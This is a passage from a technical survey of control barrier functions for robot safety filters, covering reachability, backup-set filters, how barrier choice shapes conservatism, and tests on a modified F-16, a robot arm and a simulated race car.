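V(x) = max over control laws of [min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t))].

V(x) is the smallest future gap when the robot acts to keep that gap as large as possible. A control law can keep the robot in the allowed set forever if and only if V(x) is at least zero.

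For the approaching cart, the best control law is full braking, and the smallest future gap is the one left when the cart stops. V is therefore d − v²/4, the stopping-distance barrier. Reachability extends the same idea to robots whose best manoeuvre is not obvious, because V satisfies an equation that a computer can solve:

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max over permitted u of ∇V·(f(x) + g(x)u) } = 0.

At each state, neither of the two terms is negative and at least one is zero. If the first is zero, the tightest moment is now. If the second is zero, the tightest moment lies ahead, and the best command keeps V constant until then. In both cases some permitted command prevents V from falling, so V meets the barrier condition for every decay function. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two frameworks in this way.

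The value function can also be computed for the worst disturbance at every moment. If the cart's full braking can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2 m/s², the worst-case value function is d − v²/3.

V may lack a gradient at some states. For example, it can have a kink where a robot heads straight for an obstacle and can pass equally well on either side, because the best manoeuvre switches from left to right there. Viscosity solutions define what it means for V to satisfy the equation at such points, and *Viscosity CBFs* (2025) applies this theory to barrier functions.

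The main obstacle is the size of the calculation. The standard method stores V on a grid covering every combination of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 values and the three-variable cruise control model needs a million. A seven-joint arm with torque commands has 14 state variables and would need 10²⁸ values. Agrawal and Panagou give this poor scaling as a reason for their method, and Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, conclude that it rules out reachability for high-dimensional systems in practice. Where the grid is small enough, the filter needs little online computation because it only looks up V and its gradient.

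*Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) uses reachability to improve a candidate barrier function that the designer already has.

### Backup sets

The backup set method replaces the search for the best manoeuvre with one manoeuvre the designer already trusts. Singletary and colleagues describe it as combining a backup controller, such as full braking, with a small backup set, inside the allowed set, that the robot never leaves while the backup controller runs.

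At each control cycle, the software simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over now and ran for T seconds. Let φ_b(θ, x) be the simulated state after θ seconds, let h be zero or more in the allowed set, and let h_b be zero or more in the backup set. The barrier function is

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }.

If h_I ≥ 0, the simulated robot stays in the allowed set for all T seconds and ends in the backup set, where the backup controller can keep it indefinitely. The states with h_I ≥ 0 therefore form a control invariant set inside the allowed set. The backup controller obeys the motor limits, so the proof of invariance already accounts for them.

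Suppose the designer of the cart's filter has not calculated the stopping distance but knows that the exponential barrier with p = 2 per second is valid at speeds up to 1 m/s. The backup set then contains the states with v ≤ 1 and d ≥ v/2, so h_b is the smaller of 1 − v and d − v/2, in metres and seconds. If T is 1 second, full braking reduces the speed by 2 m/s, so the method certifies no approach faster than 3 m/s, however far away the wall is. If T is 2.5 seconds, the cart always comes to rest in the simulation. For an approaching cart, h_I is then the smaller of 1 and d − v²/4, and the certified set is the largest possible.

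This depends on a good choice of backup controller. A backup that brakes at only 1 m/s² would certify a speed of 5 m/s only from at least 12.5 m away, instead of 6.25 m. A robot travelling at 4 m/s may be able to swerve around a narrow post 3 m away, but a braking backup cannot certify that state.

### Why the gradient is costly

To use h_I in a quadratic program, the filter needs its gradient, which shows how a small change in the present state would change the simulated future. When the tightest moment θ\* lies along the path, the chain rule gives

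∇h_I(x) = Q(θ\*)ᵀ ∇h(φ_b(θ\*, x)), with Q = ∂φ_b/∂x.

For the cart, the gap after θ seconds of full braking is d − vθ + θ². Its derivative is 1 with respect to d and −θ with respect to v. At 4 m/s the cart stops after two seconds, so each additional 0.1 m/s of initial speed reduces the final gap by 20 cm.

Most robots have no such formula, and the software has to calculate Q alongside the simulation from

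Q̇ = A(θ)Q, Q(0) = I,

where A contains the derivatives of the robot's motion under the backup controller with respect to every state variable. A robot with n state variables needs n numbers for the simulated state but n² for Q, and updating Q takes about n³ multiplications per time step. The quadrotor model in Singletary and colleagues has 13 state variables, so Q has 169 entries. A humanoid with 30 joints and a freely moving body has 72 state variables, which makes 5,184 entries and about 370,000 multiplications per step. The software must also differentiate the model and the backup controller along the whole path and repeat the work in every control cycle.

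Singletary and colleagues avoid the gradient with a filter that blends the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_nom + λu_b, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I)).

Here u_b is the backup command, and the constant β sets how close to the edge the blending becomes noticeable. On the edge, λ is 1 and the robot executes the backup manoeuvre, which keeps it in the safe set. Far inside the set, λ is almost zero. If the motor limits form a box, any mixture of two permitted commands is also permitted. The filter needs only the simulation, not a solver, which made it practical for the version flown on a modified F-16.

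The blended filter, however, no longer makes the smallest possible change to the command. Suppose the cart coasts towards the wall at 0.5 m/s from 1 m away, and β is 2 per metre. A quadratic program with the stopping-distance barrier and a gain of 1 per second would leave the command unchanged, but the blended filter has λ = 0.15 and brakes at 0.3 m/s².

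## How the choice of barrier function sets the robot's caution

The blended filter brakes a cart that could safely have coasted. Control engineers call this conservatism, meaning restriction beyond what safety requires. In a filter built on a quadratic program, it has three sources. The safe set may leave out states from which the robot could have stayed safe, the barrier function h that describes the set may fall quickly during harmless motion, and the decay function may allow h to fall only slowly.

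### The safe set

Both the exponential barrier with p = 0.4 per second and the stopping-distance barrier respect the cart's braking limit, but they require very different gaps.

| Speed | Exponential barrier, p = 0.4 | Stopping-distance barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 3 m/s | 7.5 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 m/s | 12.5 m | 6.25 m |

The exponential barrier is most overcautious at low speed, where robots in tight spaces spend most of their time. At a gap of 2 m it limits the cart to 0.8 m/s, while the stopping-distance barrier allows 2.8 m/s. Changing the second-level gain does not change the exponential barrier's limit. The optimal and conservative cruise control barriers differ in the same way.

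The stopping-distance barrier gives the largest possible safe set for the cart because the cart can only brake. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu (2026) argue in *SC3BF* that for a vehicle that can steer, such barriers reject states from which it could swerve past the obstacle. Their simulated robot has a top speed of 3.5 m/s, brakes at up to 5 m/s² and can turn on a radius of about 0.7 m. At top speed, it needs 1.2 m to stop but less than 0.6 m to swerve around a stationary obstacle like those in their tests.

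Barriers based on relative velocity let the filter use the robot's steering. The collision cone contains every relative velocity that would lead to a collision if the robot and obstacle kept their current velocities. An early barrier of this kind keeps the relative velocity outside the cone at any distance or speed, so it prevents a robot from creeping towards a post 20 m away, even at 0.1 m/s.

Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu shift the cone so that the robot may approach at a limited rate. In the simplest version, the permitted closing speed is

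c = κdv²,

where v is the robot's speed and d is the length of the tangent from the robot to a disc around the obstacle, enlarged by the robot's radius. With their value of κ = 0.18, a robot may drive straight at a stationary obstacle at 3.5 m/s if d is at least 1.6 m. At 1 m/s, d must be at least 5.6 m, although the robot could stop within 10 cm. The shifted cone therefore still excludes many safe states at low speed.

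In the simulations, the robot had to cross a field of moving obstacles. The tests covered 100 random layouts for each number of obstacles, and each method used the decay gain that brought the robot to the goal most often.

| Barrier | 20 obstacles | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision cone | 22% | 6% | 0% |
| Collision cone, edges separate | 53% | 38% | 12% |
| Parabola instead of cone | 84% | 48% | 17% |
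| Shifted cone | 92% | 67% | 27% |

The parabola also allows slow approaches, but its proof assumes a minimum speed and a minimum clearance that its controller does not enforce. The figures for the shifted cone come from a version in which c grows slightly faster with distance.

### The function that describes the set

Two barrier functions can have the same safe set and still make the robot behave differently. For the approaching cart, the stopping-distance barrier d − v²/(2a) measures spare distance. The function √(2ad) − v measures spare speed, which is how much faster the cart could go and still stop in time. Both are zero exactly when the gap equals the stopping distance. With a = 2 m/s² and a decay gain of 1 per second, they limit the cart's acceleration as follows.

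| Gap and speed | Spare distance | Spare speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 m, 5 m/s | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 10 m, 5 m/s | −0.5 m/s² | −0.26 m/s² |
| 1 m, 1 m/s | −0.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 4 m, 1 m/s | 5.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

At the edge of the set, both barrier functions require full braking. Inside the set, which one is more cautious depends on distance and speed. At 10 m and 5 m/s, the spare-speed barrier requires about half as much braking as the other, but at 4 m and 1 m/s it allows less than half as much acceleration.

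A different decay function can sometimes make up for the choice of h. If the decay function is linear, multiplying h by a constant has no effect, because both sides of the barrier condition are multiplied by the same factor. For a round obstacle of radius R, a robot at distance ρ from the centre can use either ρ − R or ρ² − R² as h. With speed commands, a gain of 1 per second and R = 1 m, these functions allow the following approach speeds.

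| Distance from centre | h = ρ − R | h = ρ² − R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| 10 m | 9 m/s | 4.95 m/s |

Outside the obstacle, ρ² − R² is an increasing function of ρ − R, so a suitable nonlinear decay function would make the two filters identical. This does not work for the cart's two functions, because spare distance equals spare speed multiplied by (√(2ad) + v)/(2a), and this factor varies between states with the same spare distance.

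Simulations by Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu show how much the choice of barrier function can matter even when the safe set stays the same. The plain collision cone describes the set with one function, whereas the version with separate edges gives each edge of the cone its own function and enforces the barrier condition for at least one of them. With 20 obstacles, the robot reached the goal in 22% of runs with the plain version and 53% with separate edges. However, using separate edges requires solving a mixed-integer program, because the solver also has to choose a side for every obstacle, and this scales poorly as obstacles are added.

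A poorly chosen barrier function can also distort the robot's path. *Collision Avoidance for Ellipsoidal Rigid Bodies with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) discusses an earlier barrier for ellipses based on the discriminant of an equation. The discriminant is positive when the ellipses are apart but is not proportional to the distance between them, so the bodies can make unreasonable movements.

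### The decay function

The stopping-distance barrier shows the effect of the decay gain most clearly, because its safe set does not depend on the gain. Suppose the cart approaches the wall at 5 m/s and its nominal command is to coast. The table starts at a gap of 16.25 m, where the most cautious of the three filters begins to act.

| Gain | Braking required at 10 m and 5 m/s | Gap when the filter first acts | Hardest braking | Time to reach 2 m |
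|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 1.25 m/s² | 16.25 m | 1.2 m/s² | 3.9 s |
| 1 per second | 0.5 m/s² | 11.25 m | 1.6 m/s² | 3.3 s |
| 4 per second | none | 7.5 m | 2.0 m/s² | 3.1 s |

With a high gain, the filter leaves the nominal command unchanged for longer but then has to brake harder. The time saved shrinks as the gain rises. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 1 saves 0.6 seconds, but raising it from 1 to 4 saves only 0.2 seconds and uses the full braking force.

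A high gain also leaves less room for error. With gain γ, the filter first slows a coasting cart when its spare distance is v/γ, or 1/γ seconds of travel at its current speed. For a cart moving at 5 m/s, a gain of 4 per second makes that 1.25 m, or a quarter of a second. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds late, the cart travels 1.5 m before it starts to slow, and it hits the wall at 1 m/s even with full braking from then on. With a gain of 1 per second, the same delay uses up 1.5 m of the 5 m of spare distance, so the cart can still stop in time.

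The model of the speed-commanded cart has no braking limit, so a high gain can require speed changes that no real cart could follow. At 5 m/s and a gain of 4 per second, the filter first acts 1.25 m from the wall and requires a deceleration of 20 m/s², four times as much as with a gain of 1.

### Obstacle shapes

Designers often enclose the robot and each obstacle in a circle or sphere, because the distance between two spheres has a simple formula with a smooth gradient. This suits round objects but wastes space around long or flat ones. A robot 0.6 m long and 0.3 m wide needs a circle 0.67 m across. The robot could walk through a corridor 0.5 m wide with 10 cm to spare on each side, but its circle is too wide to fit.

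Liao, Li and colleagues measured this effect in simulation with a four-legged robot of this size in *Walking in Narrow Spaces* (2022). They built the barrier into a predictive controller, which plans a short stretch of motion ahead, rather than using a separate filter. One version enclosed the robot and the obstacles in circles, and the other used polygons.

| Map | Completed with circles | Completed with polygons |
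|---|---|---|
| Cluttered space | 24 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Long narrow corridor | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

On the first map, the robot also needed less time with polygons, averaging 8.4 seconds compared with 13.5 with circles. On the second map, it could not enter the corridor with circles. Some failures with polygons occurred because the route planner ignored the robot's shape.

Finding the distance between two polygons means solving an optimisation problem for the closest pair of points, because there is no simple formula. The gradient of the distance can jump when that pair changes. Liao and colleagues use the dual of this problem, a maximisation in which every permitted solution gives a lower bound on the squared distance. Any solution with a large enough bound proves that the robot is far enough away, so the controller can search for one while it plans the motion, without finding the exact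 distance. With four obstacles of 15 corners each, the whole calculation took about 25 milliseconds.

*Duality-based Convex Optimization for Real-time Obstacle Avoidance between Polytopes* (2021) uses the distance between polygons in a quadratic program. In simulation, the program steered an L-shaped sofa with arms 1 m long around the corner of a corridor 1 m wide. A circle around the sofa would be about 1.4 m across, too wide for the corridor. Treating each arm as a separate polygon also lets the inner corner of the corridor reach into the space between the arms.

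For speed-commanded robots, there is a simpler barrier for obstacles with flat faces. *PolyMerge* (2026) gives it in the form

h(p) = min over obstacles of [max over faces of n·(p − w)],

where p is the robot's position, n is the outward direction of a face and w is a point on that face. The maximum is positive if p lies outside at least one face, which means that it is outside the obstacle. For a spherical robot, the designer subtracts the radius r. This is exact beside a flat face but too cautious at corners. A robot of radius 0.5 m approaching a right-angled corner along the diagonal must keep its centre 0.71 m away instead of 0.5 m.

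Other methods replace the exact distance with a smooth function that never exceeds it. The formula in *Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance* (2025) needs no optimisation during operation, though it may fail when the command has limits. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) argues that smooth approximations can be overly conservative for real objects such as vehicles, and calculates the exact distance instead. According to *Iterative Convex Optimization with Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance among Polytopes* (2026), barriers that use a local linear approximation of the gradient can compensate for the error and remain safe, but they also become more conservative, especially near corners.

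### Combining barriers smoothly

A robot among many obstacles can merge their barriers into one function instead of adding a constraint for each. The exact combination is the smallest of the values hᵢ, but its gradient jumps where a different barrier becomes the smallest. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, replace the minimum with

h = −(1/κ) ln(Σ e^(−κhᵢ)).

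The sum is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the smallest hᵢ, and at most N times that term if there are N barriers. It follows that

min hᵢ − (ln N)/κ ≤ h ≤ min hᵢ.

The margin given by the combined function is never larger than the exact margin, so its safe set lies inside the exact one. The two margins differ by at most (ln N)/κ, or 0.23 m for ten distance barriers with κ = 10 per metre.

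The loss reaches this maximum only where all ten barriers have the same value. If one obstacle is 1 m closer than the other nine, the loss is about 0.04 mm. The loss matters more in narrow passages, where the robot is close to two obstacles at once. Midway between two walls, it is (ln 2)/10, or 6.9 cm. If the robot has 13 cm of free width, it is 6.5 cm from contact on each side when centered, so the combined safe set contains no position between the walls.

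Some requirements need only one of several conditions to hold. To avoid a rectangle, for example, a point robot must be left of it, right of it, above it or below it. For this case, Molnar and Ames approximate the maximum with

h = (1/κ) ln(Σ e^(κhᵢ)) − b/κ.

Without the buffer b, this function overstates the margin, and its safe set can include positions inside the obstacle. A buffer of ln N always prevents this. With four sides and κ = 2 per metre, the robot must stay at least 0.69 m from the middle of a long side. Only two sides meet at each corner, so Molnar and Ames also try b = ln 2, which reduces the distance to 0.35 m and brings the edge of the safe set very close to the corners. *Navigating Polytopes with Safety* (2025) notes that a similar formula may need no buffer, because it already underestimates the distance.

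Raising κ reduces the loss but makes the function less smooth. When Molnar and Ames let κ grow without limit in simulation, the safe set regained its sharp corner and the filtered command jumped as the robot passed it. The designer must also check separately that the combined function is a control barrier function, because the slopes of opposing barriers can cancel and leave the command with no effect on the function.

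*A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) compared a merged barrier of this kind with a program with one high-order constraint per barrier. The program with separate constraints became infeasible in 103 cases, although some of these failures were minor and did not lead to a safety violation.

### Tuned and learned barriers

The set-based filter of Wabersich and colleagues separates the choice of safe set from the choice of caution. It applies to linear models in discrete time. The designer first calculates a convex control invariant set Ω that contains the origin in its interior, then defines

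h(x) = 1 − (the smallest factor by which Ω must be scaled to contain x).

At the origin h is 1, on the edge it is 0, and two thirds of the way out it is one third. The barrier describes Ω exactly, so this step adds no conservatism to the set. With a linear decay function, the filter requires

h(next step) ≥ (1 − s) · h(now),

where s lies between 0 and 1. At s = 1, the filter acts only to keep the next state inside Ω. A smaller s makes it act earlier and more gently.

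The same value of s lets h shrink faster when the time steps are shorter. Wabersich and colleagues simulated the steering of a car at 30 km/h, using 50-millisecond steps, and compared s = 0.05 with s = 0.1. At s = 0.05, h takes at least 0.68 seconds to halve. Their electric motor experiment used 150-microsecond steps and values of s from 0.2 to 1. At s = 0.2, h can halve in about 0.47 milliseconds. In both tests, lower values of s produced earlier and smoother corrections.

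The method relies on efficient ways of calculating Ω. For a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, Wabersich and colleagues used a zonotope, a symmetric, flat-faced shape described by a short list of vectors. Calculating a set that also tolerates disturbances took them about one second, while the standard algorithm for the largest control invariant set had not finished after 24 hours. They used a copy of their set scaled to 90% as the safe set, to guarantee that the filter could bring the state back from slightly outside it. In ten dimensions, the scaled copy has only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original volume.

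Other methods learn the barrier function itself. *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints* (2024) trains a function to make the safe set as large as the command limits allow. According to the paper, input-constrained barriers do not guarantee that their safe set is the largest possible.

A barrier proven safe for every robot of a certain type can be much more cautious than one checked for a particular robot. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a family of candidate barriers for a bicycle-like vehicle. Some parameter values are guaranteed to work but are too cautious to be practical, so a verification program checks less cautious values that the user chooses. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu prove a safe value of κ for the shifted cone by bounding the worst drift and the weakest effect of the command separately, although these two extremes need not occur in the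 same state. For their simulated robot, the formula gives κ = 0.014, while their numerical procedure verifies 0.18, about 13 times as large.

The decay gain can also change during operation. *Soft Actor-Critic-based Control Barrier Adaptation for Robust Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2025) argues that no constant gain suits every environment, because a value that is safe in one place may cause deadlock in another. Its learned policy uses observations of the surroundings to set how fast the gain rises or falls, within limits the user chooses. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses camera images, so the gain can depend on what an obstacle is as well as its distance. The tests compare this filter with fixed-gain filters and one that adapts to geometry alone.

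For a barrier of relative degree one, varying the gain does not weaken the guarantee. By the comparison argument, h stays at or above its starting value multiplied by e^(−∫γ dt), which is positive for any bounded gain. This requires the program to have a solution, which the stopping-distance barrier ensures for every gain. With an exponential barrier, changing the first-level gain p changes the safe set. At 5 m and 3 m/s, the cart is inside the set when p is 1 per second, but lowering p to 0.5 per second reduces the permitted speed to 2.5 m/s and leaves the cart outside.

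*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) addresses this problem by checking each candidate set of parameters over a limited time ahead. An ensemble of neural networks predicts which candidates will pass. The robot stays safe as long as the filter always has valid parameters for the next interval. In simulations of five types of vehicle, the method was less conservative than fixed parameters, with low but nonzero rates of collision and infeasibility.

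### Measures of conservatism

One can measure a filter's caution by the volume of its safe set, but the result depends on which states the designer counts. For the cart at speeds of up to 5 m/s, the safe set of the exponential barrier with p = 0.4 covers 51% of the stopping-distance set if one counts gaps up to 10 m, and 96% if one counts gaps up to 100 m. The volume also does not depend on the decay function, so it cannot show whether a filter acts early or late.

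Another measure of caution is how closely the robot approaches its limit. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) applies this measure to cruise control with a required headway of 1.8 seconds. A controller designed for the worst possible resistance force keeps a larger gap than required, while one that estimates the force during the drive stays closer to the limit. Staying closer is an improvement only if the estimate is reliable.

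A filter's interference can be measured by the size of its corrections, but different formulas can rank the same filters differently. A cart that coasts towards the wall at 5 m/s ends up at rest with any decay gain, so the total correction, braking multiplied by time, is always 5 m/s. If the braking is squared before it is added up, the total is about twice as high with a gain of 4 as with a gain of 0.5, so the filter that intervenes earliest counts as the least intrusive.

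Averages over successful runs can also mislead. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu measure each correction relative to the limits on acceleration and steering. With 20 obstacles, the average correction was 0.12 for the collision cone with separate edges and 0.36 for the parabola. But the robot reached its goal in 84% of layouts with the parabola and in only 53% with the separate edges, so the two averages cover different runs. The layouts where only the parabola succeeded may have needed larger corrections. The shifted cone had both the highest success rate and the smallest average correction, 0.05.

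The share of completed tasks is the measure closest to what a robot's owner cares about, but it depends on more than the filter's caution. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu count collisions and infeasible programs as failures, along with runs that take too long. The share also depends on the nominal controller. In *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints*, the robot could not reach some goals inside the safe set because its nominal controller ignored the obstacles. A controller that accounted for the obstacles could have reached more goals with the same barrier.

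## Filters on real robots and around learned policies

The central theorem assumes that the filter acts continuously, has an exact model and receives the true state. All three assumptions fail to some degree on a real robot. Designers compensate with margins, and the speed-commanded cart shows how large these need to be.

### Sampling and delay

A digital filter calculates a command, and the motors hold it until the next run. Suppose the cart's nominal command is always too fast, so the filter returns γd, and let T be the time between runs. During this time the gap shrinks from d to

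d − γdT = (1 − γT)d.

The cart therefore stays safe only if γT ≤ 1. With a gain of 4 per second, a filter that runs every 0.5 seconds commands 4 m/s when the wall is 1 m away, and the cart hits the wall 0.25 seconds later, before the filter runs again. If the filter ran 150 times a second, as Wilkinson and colleagues' arm filter does, the cart would be safe at any gain up to 150 per second.

Most robots do not allow such an exact calculation, so designers add a margin. With linear decay, the barrier condition is ḣ + γh ≥ 0. Suppose the filter runs every T seconds, and this sum can fall by at most L per second while the motors hold a command. Requiring ḣ + γh ≥ LT at each run then keeps the sum from becoming negative before the next. For the cart, L is 5γ because its top speed is 5 m/s. With a gain γ of 1 per second and 20 runs a second, LT is 0.25 m/s, and the cart stops 25 cm from the wall.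 The exact calculation shows that this cart needs no margin, so the general rule can be quite cautious.

Delay is more dangerous than sampling. If each command takes effect τ seconds late, the gap follows

ḋ(t) = −γd(t − τ),

and the cart stays off the wall only if γτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With a gain of 4 per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a cart that starts from rest 1 m away hits the wall 0.26 seconds after it begins to move, at 3.1 m/s. A simple remedy is to subtract the distance the cart could cover during the delay, here 1 m, from the measured gap. The prediction method of Kiss and colleagues needs a margin only for errors in the predicted state.

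### Errors in the model and in perception

Some model errors are harmless. If the cart's wheels are 5% larger than the model assumes, the cart drives 5% faster than commanded, and the gap shrinks as e^(−1.05γt) but still never reaches zero. But if the floor is a conveyor belt that carries the cart towards the wall at 0.1 m/s, the error is constant, and the cart is still moving at that speed when the filter commands a standstill. As with a tracking error, the designer then needs a margin equal to the speed error divided by the gain.

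If the sensor overestimates the gap by up to 5 cm, the designer subtracts 5 cm from h. Speed errors can require a larger margin. With the stopping-distance barrier, if a cart moves at 5.2 m/s but its sensor reads 5 m/s, the calculated stopping distance is 51 cm too short.

| Speed-commanded cart | Gain 1 per second | Gain 4 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time between filter runs | 1 s | 0.25 s |
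| Longest delay | 0.37 s | 0.09 s |
| Margin for a speed error of 0.1 m/s | 10 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Margin for a position error of 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |

A high gain reduces the effect of drift but requires faster computers and motors. It does not help when the position estimate is wrong. If the sensors miss an obstacle altogether, the robot can hit it however large the safety margin is.

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

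Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, while the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The tests covered fourteen scenarios in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. According to the paper, this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

The filter used the backup set method. It blended the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program, because a quadratic program needs a gradient that takes a lot of computation for an aircraft model.

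An aircraft cannot stop in front of a boundary, so its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The radius of such a turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration of gravity. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60°, that is about 2.4 km, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary must begin its turn at least that far away. A steeper bank tightens the turn but increases the load on the pilot, from 2 g at 60° to 3.9 g at 75°.

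In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, and the aircraft stayed within both limits. In the geofence test, the boundary was a vertical wall. The filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the wall, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the wall. Other tests combined the geofence with altitude and load limits. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed these limits.

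The paper reports success in all fourteen scenarios, but the measured load exceeded its limits of 0.2 to 4 g by fractions of a g. The filter enforced these limits by clipping the load command instead of using a barrier. Clipping would have been enough if the aircraft had responded as the model predicted, with a simple lag and no overshoot, but the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest either adding a margin to the clipped command or using a better model of the response.

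The flights also revealed two weaknesses. The aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. The filter began to act quite far from the altitude floor. A blending function that took control from the pilot more sharply would have reduced the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

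The tests are strong evidence that the method works on a fast machine with an uncooperative operator, but weaker evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the fourteen scenarios had been independent repetitions of one test, fourteen successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. The paper does not report a control rate or any comparison flights without the filter.

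Earlier outdoor tests applied the same method to a quadrotor. It stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a vertical geofence.

### A simulated arm with many barriers

In Morton and Pavone's simulations, an operator drove a seven-joint Franka arm towards the edge of each of 168 barriers, which covered joint limits, collisions, the workspace and postures in which the arm loses mobility. No barrier function became negative. The paper shows this for one adversarial motion and does not give the number of trials. The filter ran well over 1,000 times a second with decay gains of 10 per second, so the time between updates was hardly a concern.

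A second test compared two ways of filtering a fast back-and-forth motion that led into a forbidden region. One filter computed joint speeds and relied on a lower-level controller to follow them, and the other computed torques and accounted for the torque limits. Both kept the hand out of the forbidden region, but with the speed filter the hand left its straight path because the motors could not always deliver the speeds the filter computed. Morton and Pavone advise against very fast motions on arms that accept only speed commands.

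They also acknowledge that neither slack variables nor added torque limits preserve the guarantee, although both often work in practice.

### A race car with a learned barrier

A safety filter with the wrong model can be worse than no filter. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, simulated a small race car on a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide. Its tyres could lose grip, its steering turned at a limited rate and its motor responded with a lag. They compared a planner alone, with a high-order barrier filter based on a simpler car model, and with their own filter. They tested all three on the same 200 obstacle layouts, none of which they had used for tuning.

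| Speed and filter | Finished | Crashed or left the track | Stalled | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s, no filter | 172 | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| 3.5 m/s, simpler model | 122 | 58 | 14 | 6 |
| 3.5 m/s, learned filter | 166 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| 4.0 m/s, no filter | 168 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| 4.0 m/s, simpler model | 55 | 70 | 18 | 57 |
| 4.0 m/s, learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

The simpler model left out tyre grip and the lags in steering and motor. With the filter based on this model, the number of unsafe runs at 3.5 m/s rose from one to 58. The filter enforced a barrier condition that was valid for a car that responds instantly, but the simulated car responded with a delay.

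The learned filter is an integral barrier filter that uses neural networks for both its model and its barrier function. To train the barrier function, Vamsi and colleagues simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each sampled state and labelled the state safe only if at least one avoided the obstacle. At low speed, this gives nearly the same labels as checking whether the car is touching the obstacle, but above 4 m/s, 4.4% of the states outside the obstacle were labelled unsafe.

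A trained network makes mistakes, so this barrier function needs a margin too. The obstacle network rated 1.7% of the unsafe states in the test data as safe. When Vamsi and colleagues required h ≥ 0.2 instead of h ≥ 0, that share fell to zero, and they used this margin on the track.

The filter took less than 8 milliseconds per step on average, within the 20 milliseconds available, and its program had a solution at all 74,590 steps with recorded solver data. A solution always exists because the barrier constraints have slack variables and can be relaxed to keep the command within the actuator limits, which have no slack. The result therefore confirms that the filter's commands stayed within the actuator limits, but not that the barrier condition held. The evidence for safety is that there were no crashes in 200 runs, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to 1.5% at 95% confidence.

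Most of the crashes the filter prevented seem to have become stalls. At 4.0 m/s, there were 12 fewer unsafe runs with the filter, 11 more stalls and only one more finish. Vamsi and colleagues list deadlock in front of obstacles and tests on a real car among the open problems. At 6 m/s, the method fails because the front tyres slide. Turning the wheels further no longer turns the car more sharply, and the filter steers the car into the wall.

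### Why the guarantee does not depend on the policy

The nominal command appears only in the objective of the filter's quadratic program. The barrier condition depends on the state, the model and the new command, so changing the nominal command can change which command the filter selects, but every command it can select is safe. An owner could therefore retrain or replace the policy that supplies the nominal commands without invalidating the safety proof.

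The Robotarium at Georgia Tech is a laboratory of small wheeled robots that people elsewhere can program over the internet. Their programs may contain mistakes, so a barrier filter corrects the requested motions to prevent collisions. The filter needs no information about the programs. If two robots must stay 20 cm apart, for example, a suitable barrier function is h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² − 0.04, with positions p₁ and p₂ in metres. When they are 50 cm apart and each requests 0.2 m/s towards the other, a gain of 1 per second limits their closing speed to 0.21 m/s. The smallest correction that meets this limit slows each robot to 0.105 m/s. A group of 20 robots has 190 such pairs.

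Singletary and colleagues' version of the theorem, for the blended filter, covers most policies that jump between plans, even though the jumps seem to violate the continuity premise. It allows the nominal command to jump at separate moments in time, as long as the command depends smoothly on the state between jumps. A policy that updates ten times a second and holds its command between updates meets this requirement, because the command does not depend on the state during the hold.

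The margins needed for imperfect hardware may depend on the policy, even if the theorem for the ideal case does not. In Kiss and colleagues' method, the nominal controller also acts on the predicted state, so a prediction error changes the nominal command, and the change is larger when the controller reacts more sharply to the state. A margin that was large enough for a gentle controller may therefore be too small for an abrupt one.

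Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* that treating the controller as a black box makes the filter modular but changes the behaviour engineers tuned the controller to produce. On a machine with a single command, the nominal controller has no influence while a barrier binds, because the barrier condition alone determines the command.

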